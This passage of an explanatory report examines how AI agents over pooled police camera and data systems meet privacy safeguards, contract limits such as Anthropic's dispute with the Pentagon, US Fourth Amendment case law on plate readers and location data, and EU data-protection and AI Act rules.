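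If an embedding has a maximum length of 1, two people's embeddings can be up to 2 apart, so *S* = 2. With *δ* at one in 100,000 and *ε* at 0.5, the noise is about 19. Similarity scores normally run from −1 to 1, so that much noise would make the ranking almost random. Reducing the noise to 0.1, where a good match would still stand out, would require an *ε* of around 100 or more, and the guarantee would then mean very little. A developer can use less noise by choosing a smaller *S*, but the guarantee then covers less. For instance, it might hide small changes in a picture but not whose picture it is. Fu and colleagues define *S* "under the chosen threat model", which leaves the choice to the developer.

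The paper reports that accuracy falls predictably as *ε* gets smaller but remains practical. It gives no value of *ε* for its best-known benchmark result, 97.5% on Market-1501, so a city could not use that result to judge how much accuracy it would lose at a given level of privacy.

The guarantee also protects against a different threat from the one that worries most critics of police cameras. Fu and colleagues assume an adversary who uses the search as intended but tries to learn more, for example by reconstructing a picture from an embedding or working out whose images trained the system. Noise can help against such attacks, and it would reduce the harm if someone stole the database. It does little to protect the woman in the green coat from a police officer who searches for her, because the officer only needs the search to work as intended, and it ranks the right person first 97.5% of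 the time.

One part of CityGuard's design does apply to agents: the system tracks how much of a privacy budget its searches have used and enforces a limit on queries. If each search used 0.1 and the limit were 5, an agent that ran 50 searches to answer one request would use up the budget. Unlike a rule about requests, this kind of limit restricts an agent more as it runs more searches. It would also stop an honest investigator halfway through a case, so a department would be under pressure to raise it.

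### The model supplier's terms

The language model's supplier can forbid customers to use it for some kinds of surveillance. In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using, raised public questions about how well a supplier can maintain such a ban.

Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude for domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. In January, the Pentagon requested "unrestricted use" for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to drop either limit. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* summarizes both positions. Anthropic holds that nobody can yet safely rely on Claude to run lethal weapons without human control or to watch Americans on a mass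 scale. The Pentagon holds that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department "has no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and that this would be illegal. If so, the clause would seem to rule out nothing the Pentagon wants to do. But the department also objected to giving a supplier a say in military operations. An argument for Anthropic's position is that a promise to stay within the law protects people only as far as the law does, and it is disputed in the United States when joining lawfully collected records becomes unlawful. Two civil liberties groups that supported Anthropic in court, the ACLU and CDT (2026), pointed to how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and to the dangers of applying AI tools to it.

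On February 27, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later. Whatever OpenAI's terms are, the speed of the deal shows that one supplier's refusal may not delay the Pentagon for long.

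Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because the government had relied on two different laws. It won the California case on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing it. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Lin called the government's record "slim" and found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

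Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, when a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a supply chain risk label, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. It noted that restrictions Anthropic had built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. In the majority's view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's opinions.

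On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

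Even a final victory in court might not protect the clause. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) points out that the California court did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers use its technology are protected speech. Even if the government cannot punish a supplier for criticism, it may still be free to buy from one that sets fewer limits on use.

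The appeals court's finding about blocked tasks is still evidence that a supplier's limits can work. A restriction in the model can stop a task itself, whereas a contract term depends on someone noticing a violation. This is also the Pentagon's main complaint, since a commander does not want to discover such a limit during an operation. Justice Department lawyers also argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. A city police department has far fewer experts and faces the same difficulty with any model inside its search platform.

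A model supplier's terms are likely to be a weaker check on local police than they were on the Pentagon. Police departments usually buy from a platform company, which may be able to switch models without telling the city. If the platform runs a downloadable model on its own servers, the model's developer has no practical way to see how officers use it. EFF supported Anthropic, but argues that people's exposure to surveillance should not depend on closed-door contract talks between the military and an AI company, and that Congress should set the limits in law.

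## What does the law say about adding up data that are lawful one by one?

US law has no settled answer. Police may generally watch a car on a public road without a warrant, but judges disagree about whether they may also search hundreds of stored sightings of it without one. According to the mosaic theory, searching the whole collection can require a warrant even if no single record in it does. The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) strongly protected location records from phones, but did not decide how the law treats cameras that police run themselves. European Union law has less need for such a theory because it regulates each piece of personal data from the moment someone collects it.

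### The mosaic theory, premise by premise

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Since 1967, the Supreme Court has held that the government carries out a search when it intrudes on privacy that a person expects and that society accepts as reasonable. Police then usually need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause.
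2. A single sighting of someone in public is not a search, since anyone could have been there to see it.
3. Many sightings together can reveal things that none of them reveals alone, such as a person's religion, illness or love affair.
4. People reasonably expect that nobody is compiling such a record of them, because until recently it took a team of agents to do it.
5. Compiling the record can therefore be a search, even though no single sighting was.

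Under the mosaic theory, police might be allowed to track a car for three minutes without a warrant but not for three months, to use an example from *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (Tokson, 2020). Judging the tracking as a whole was a new way to apply the Fourth Amendment. Courts had previously judged each step of an investigation separately, according to *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2012).

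Good evidence supports the third premise, including the research on unicity and the routines that plate readers can reveal. Most objections concern the other steps.

One objection to treating combined data differently is that nothing people do in public is private. Anyone on the street can see a passing car, and critics ask how a hundred sightings could contain private information if no single sighting does. The usual reply is that sightings can reveal something together that none reveals alone. For example, records of a car near a mosque on six Fridays may suggest the driver's religion.

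A more practical difficulty is deciding how detailed a picture of someone may become before it is too detailed (Blitz 2013). Officers need to know this before they search. Software could also make a numerical limit easy to evade. If judges allowed a week of records per search, an agent could run four searches and get about a month of records. The limit would have to apply to the whole investigation, and someone would have to track the total.

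Some courts look at the kind of data police collect rather than the amount. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a survey of decisions since 2018, found that many lower courts had taken this approach and argues that it lets them draw clearer lines. Under such a rule, for example, police know they need a warrant for phone location records, however few they want. But a rule for each kind of data is hard to apply to a system built to combine several kinds.

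The fourth premise also has a weakness, because expectations can change. If everyone knows that cameras record every junction, it is harder to argue that people expect not to be tracked. The theory could then protect people least where surveillance is heaviest. The Supreme Court has tried to prevent this by asking how much privacy people had from the government before the technology existed.

### From a radio beeper to a surveillance plane

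In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that police did not conduct a search when they followed a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin with the help of a radio beeper, because the car was in plain view on public roads. The Court added that different principles might apply if police ever used "dragnet type" practices to watch people around the clock.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), agents had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks. All nine justices agreed that this was a search, but the majority relied on the fact that agents had physically attached the device to the car. Five justices, in two separate opinions, also thought that tracking someone for so long invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy. Five justices therefore supported the mosaic theory, but the decision did not rest on it.

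In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a series of shop robberies had obtained, without any physical intrusion, records of the phone towers that a suspect's phone had connected to. The records gave his location an average of 101 times a day, though only to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements".

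The government had also relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people usually lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Court refused to apply it, reasoning that phones are indispensable and create these records automatically. It also called its ruling narrow and said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras.

The Baltimore case, *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), came closest to a pooled camera system. Planes photographed about 90% of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day, and the police's contractor kept the images for 45 days. People appeared only as blurred dots, which the city argued identified nobody, but police could follow a dot and use other information to work out who it was. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, narrowly ruled that using the images in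 this way was a search.

That ruling is useful to critics of pooled systems because it covers movements in public and takes account of re-identification. However, the planes alone recorded nearly everyone's outdoor movements in daylight, so the judges did not have to decide how the law treats a similar record that police build from many partial ones.

### Chatrie: two hours of phone records

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and escaped with $195,000. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were inside a certain area at a certain time. Google's Location History feature recorded a phone's location about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. Google first gave police records without names for 19 users near the credit union. Police narrowed these to nine users and received two hours of movements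 for each, then narrowed them to three and received their names, including Okello Chatrie's.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that obtaining Chatrie's records was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have treated the records as Chatrie's own papers, which the Fourth Amendment explicitly protects.

The government argued that two hours was too short to reveal much about anyone. Kagan answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic is private, and that the Fourth Amendment applies even before an intrusion "goes too far". A time limit also protects people less when police can choose any two hours from a record of someone's whole life. Kagan pointed out that under a six-hour limit, officers could ask for 6 a.m. to noon, and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

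The justices left it to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid, which depends on whether police had probable cause at each of the three steps and described specifically enough what they wanted. The ruling may not help Chatrie, because courts can admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a defective warrant. According to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), that exception will probably apply. Google has stopped keeping these records on its own servers, but many other apps still collect location data.

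### Is the mosaic theory still needed?

*Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, by the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the ruling may end the mosaic theory in practice. If even two hours of records need a warrant, judges no longer have to decide how many days of records would require one.

That is persuasive for phones but less so for cameras. Kagan stressed that a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices, and that the *Knotts* ruling depended on the car staying on public roads. The opinion also compares Location History to a personal journal that the user can consult and edit. Nobody uses police plate reads as a journal, and most drivers never see them.

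Other parts of Kagan's reasoning apply well to pooled cameras. Police did not have to choose a suspect in advance, and they don't have to when they use a network of plate readers. Kerr, a law professor at Stanford, wrote in the magazine *Reason* in September 2026 that there was good reason to expect *Chatrie* to make courts reconsider plate readers.

The mosaic theory, or something like it, therefore still matters for cameras. If every license plate read counted as a search, police would need a warrant to look at a single photograph of a street. If judges assessed each read separately and found no search, police could collect a million reads without a warrant. To avoid both results, a judge has to explain why collecting many reads can be a search when a single read is not.

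### The split over plate readers

Most judges have sided with the police. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), Massachusetts' highest court accepted the mosaic theory but found that cameras on two bridges recorded too little to make up a mosaic. It warned that enough cameras in enough places could produce one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Automated License Plate Readers, the Mosaic Theory, and the Fourth Amendment* describes the decision as probably the first appellate ruling on the question.

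*Schmidt v. Norfolk* concerned a much larger network. Two drivers sued the city of Norfolk, Virginia, over its 176 Flock cameras, which are grouped in 75 clusters. In January 2026, Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the city (*Opinion and Order*, 2026). The cameras had photographed one driver's car about 475 times and the other's about 325 times in four and a half months. On an average day, the system read each driver's full plate two or three times. When it read a plate several times in a day, the reads were typically miles apart and separated by 45 to 50 minutes. Davis concluded that the system had far more "blind spots" than cameras and could not reconstruct the whole of anyone's movements.

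The ruling is narrow. Norfolk's police had never searched the database for either driver, so the two could challenge only the collection and storage of the images, not a search. Davis also wrote that plate readers could become too intrusive at some point, but that in Norfolk the answer was "not today". A city with cameras on many successive corners might be able to track drivers much as police did with GPS in *Jones*. The drivers' lawyers, from the Institute for Justice, have appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which decided the Baltimore case.

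The first ruling on plate readers after *Chatrie* that Kerr knew of, *United States v. Riley*, also favored the police. In September 2026, a federal judge in California considered searches from two kidnapping investigations. Each had produced four photographs showing the defendant's whereabouts, which the judge found too few to amount to a detailed log.

An Oklahoma court reached the opposite conclusion. A Tulsa County deputy, Freddie Alaniz, noticed a car with a California plate and searched for it in Flock, giving "traffic violation" and "investigation" as the reasons. According to Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026), Alaniz knew only the plate's home state at the time. The search returned more than fifty sightings in several states over a month. In October 2026 Judge Sara Hill ruled in *United States v. Kyle* that the search was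 illegal and barred prosecutors from using evidence found in the car.

In response to the objection about public places, Hill argued that people expect a friend to mention having seen them drive past a store last week, but they don't expect a stranger to hand them a log, with photographs, of everywhere their car has been for 30 days and to share it with police across the country.

In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. Sanders reports in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (2026) that Lewis described each plate read as a snapshot of a car on a public road, where drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy. Hill had warned that the cameras could one day work like a fleet of drones over a whole city, but Lewis replied that a court must rule on the facts as they are.

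The number of records does not explain these results:

| Case | Records | A search? |
|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter*, phone towers | About 101 a day for a week | Yes |
| *Chatrie*, phone location | About one every two minutes, or 60 in two hours | Yes |
| *Schmidt*, plate readers | Two or three full reads a day, kept for 21 days | No |
| *Riley*, plate readers | Four photographs in each of two investigations | No |
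| *Kyle*, plate readers | More than 50 in a month | Yes |

At any time, Norfolk would have held roughly 40 to 60 full reads of each driver's plate, about as many data points as two hours of Google's records. Hill found that a search had occurred in *Kyle* even though the car appeared less than twice a day on average, which meant fewer daily records than Davis had considered. The judges differed mainly in what they compared plate readers to. Davis and Lewis compared them to ordinary security cameras, while Hill compared them to a device that follows people. The weak reason for the Oklahoma search may also have made its dangers easier to see, although the officer's motive does not determine whether something counts as a search.

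Observers disagree about which way the law is moving. Tokson's *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026) states one view in its title. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras still* (2026) argues that such victories are exceptions, and notes that a California judge dismissed a challenge to San Jose's cameras the day after Hill's ruling. Police have clearly won more of the cases, but most of the cases predate *Chatrie*.

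Appeals courts will matter more, because a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, heard arguments on the question in July in *United States v. Slaybaugh* and had not ruled by mid-September. The Sixth Circuit has *United States v. Sturdivant*, about robberies around Cleveland, Ohio. Crocker (2026), in *We’re Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*, explains that police knew the make, model and color of the robber's car but not its plate. They checked two plate reader databases for matching cars and found one that had been near the robberies. The trial judge ruled that this was not legally a search, partly because anyone can see a license plate.

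*Sturdivant* is closer than the other cases to what an AI agent would do, because police combined two databases and started with a description instead of a suspect. Such a search examines many drivers to find one. In Norfolk, the two drivers could not challenge searches of the database because police had never searched for them. If police checked every car against a suspicious pattern, each driver could argue that the search had included them. No court in these cases has ruled on that argument.

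### What would change if police joined plate reads with other feeds?

In its own legal paper, Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025), the company argues that its cameras take separate pictures at fixed places and do not keep an "always-on dossier" on anyone. Judges who agreed relied on facts about plate readers alone. Other feeds could change most of these:

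| What is true of plate readers alone | What a pooled system could add |
|---|---|
| They record a car only at certain points | Street cameras between those points |
| They lose the driver when the car parks | Cameras in shops, stations and lobbies |
| They seldom show where a trip began or ended | Doorbell cameras, or location data from phones |
| They do not name the driver | The vehicle register and commercial identity databases |
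| Someone has to fill in the gaps | An agent that does it from one request |

Joining the feeds might still not change the legal result. The Norfolk drivers argued that plate reads become a search if police can combine them with other information to work out someone's movements. Davis rejected this, reasoning that the more work police must do to fill the gaps, such as following a suspect, interviewing people or collecting doorbell video, the less the cameras themselves can be said to track anyone. In the Baltimore case, the Fourth Circuit had also refused to treat separate kinds of surveillance as one "hodgepodge" search.

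The answer depends mainly on whether a pooled system counts as one technology or several. Davis assumed that an officer has to fetch each extra piece of data, which takes time and limits how many people police can investigate. In a system like Fusus, many of the pieces are already in the same software, and an agent can fit them together in minutes. A court could reasonably treat that software as one technology and ask what it reveals as a whole. It could also decide that each feed remains lawful and that the agent only does what a diligent detective would. Judges have yet to choose between the two views, because none of these cases involved an agent.

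The answer could depend on details that a city controls. Norfolk keeps plate reads for 21 days, and a Virginia statute bars its police from sharing them outside the state. The statute also lets police use plate data only to investigate a crime they reasonably suspect has happened, find missing or endangered people, or follow up certain alerts. Davis took these limits as some evidence that the system respected what the public expects. A city that kept records for a year and connected them to every private camera would have a weaker case.

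### Buying the data instead

Even a strict warrant rule leaves a large gap if police can buy the same information. Data brokers sell location records from phone apps. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that US agencies take the *Carpenter* rule to cover only records they force a company to hand over, not records they buy. On that view, an agency that needs a warrant to demand two hours of someone's movements from one company could buy months of them from another without asking a judge.

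In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from several apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. The Defense Intelligence Agency has also received smartphone location data, including data from phones inside the United States.

The government's position has some logic, since it can seem odd to forbid only the police to buy data that brokers offer to advertisers and others. But the police, unlike advertisers, can arrest people. The justices in *Chatrie* did not rule on purchases, but they rejected the idea that people give up their privacy by using ordinary phone services, which weakens the claim that users agreed to the sale.

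The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped federal agencies from buying certain data that they otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It passed the House of Representatives in 2024, but the Senate never took it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in 2026. Under a 2024 federal policy, intelligence agencies are supposed to protect "sensitive" data they buy, but each agency decides which data are sensitive.

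Purchased data matter particularly for pooled systems because they can supply the private part of a person's day, after they have parked and gone indoors. Such data were also part of the background to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, since the two sides could agree that mass surveillance was illegal without agreeing on whether the term covered purchased data.

### The European approach: limiting the purpose

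The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including a license plate or a clear image of a pedestrian. It applies without anyone having to show what the data reveal when combined. Purpose limitation, one of its main principles, requires organizations to collect data for specific, stated purposes and bars them from using the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. For example, a city that records plates to collect a congestion charge cannot simply give them to an AI agent that looks for suspicious driving.

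Police work under a separate law, the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which contains a looser version of purpose limitation. Police may reuse data for a different policing purpose if a law authorizes it and the use is necessary and proportionate. National parliaments can also pass laws that give police access to data from other bodies. Governments can therefore pool data under purpose limitation, but they have to state why, and a court can review the reason.

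Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied this kind of reasoning to pooled police data in February 2023. The states of Hesse and Hamburg had authorized police to join their databases and analyze them automatically, and Hesse was already doing so with software from Palantir. The court found both laws unconstitutional because they set too low a threshold for such analysis. It treated joining and analyzing data as a separate intrusion from the original collection, and held that broader and more open-ended analysis needs a stronger justification. It did not ban the software, and it gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its law. The decision goes further than the US rulings because it makes the method of analysis part of the legal test.

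### The AI Act's ban on live identification

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. This means identifying people from a distance, without significant delay, by comparing their faces or other physical or behavioral traits with a reference database. The Act's introductory text mentions gait and voice as well as faces, so using a different sensor does not necessarily avoid the ban.

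The ban has three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Police can use an exception only if their country has passed a law that allows it. They may look only for specific people, and must first get permission from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start at once, but must ask within 24 hours, and must stop and delete the data if refused. The exceptions cover many of the cases police cite to justify pooled systems, such as missing children, so the Act mainly rules out routine scanning of crowds.

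The ban on live identification does not cover searches of stored footage, so police may record a square all day and run face recognition on the video later. The Act classes such systems as high-risk and requires police who are looking for a suspect to ask for permission no later than 48 hours after they start. They do not need permission for the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime or a missing person. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not suspend the ban.

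Cross-camera matching probably also falls outside the ban if the software follows someone by clothing and does not try to identify them. The software could then follow the woman in the green coat live across a city, as long as nobody compared her face with a database. Data protection law would still apply, because an officer could identify her later.

The ban covers police and those acting on their behalf, so a shop that uses face recognition for its own purposes falls under the GDPR instead. The ban might cover a private network that sends alerts to police, like the one in New Orleans, depending on whether it was acting on their behalf. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

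The Act also bans using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of that person or an assessment of their personality. This might cover software that marks drivers as likely criminals only because of how they travel, but it does not cover software that helps officers assess an existing suspicion based on objective facts linked to a crime.

Plate numbers and phone identifiers are not biometric data, so the ban on live identification does not restrict searches that use them. An agent could follow a car from one plate reader to the next and get the owner's name from the vehicle register without analyzing a face. In Europe, data protection law and each country's rules for its police would be the main limits on that search.
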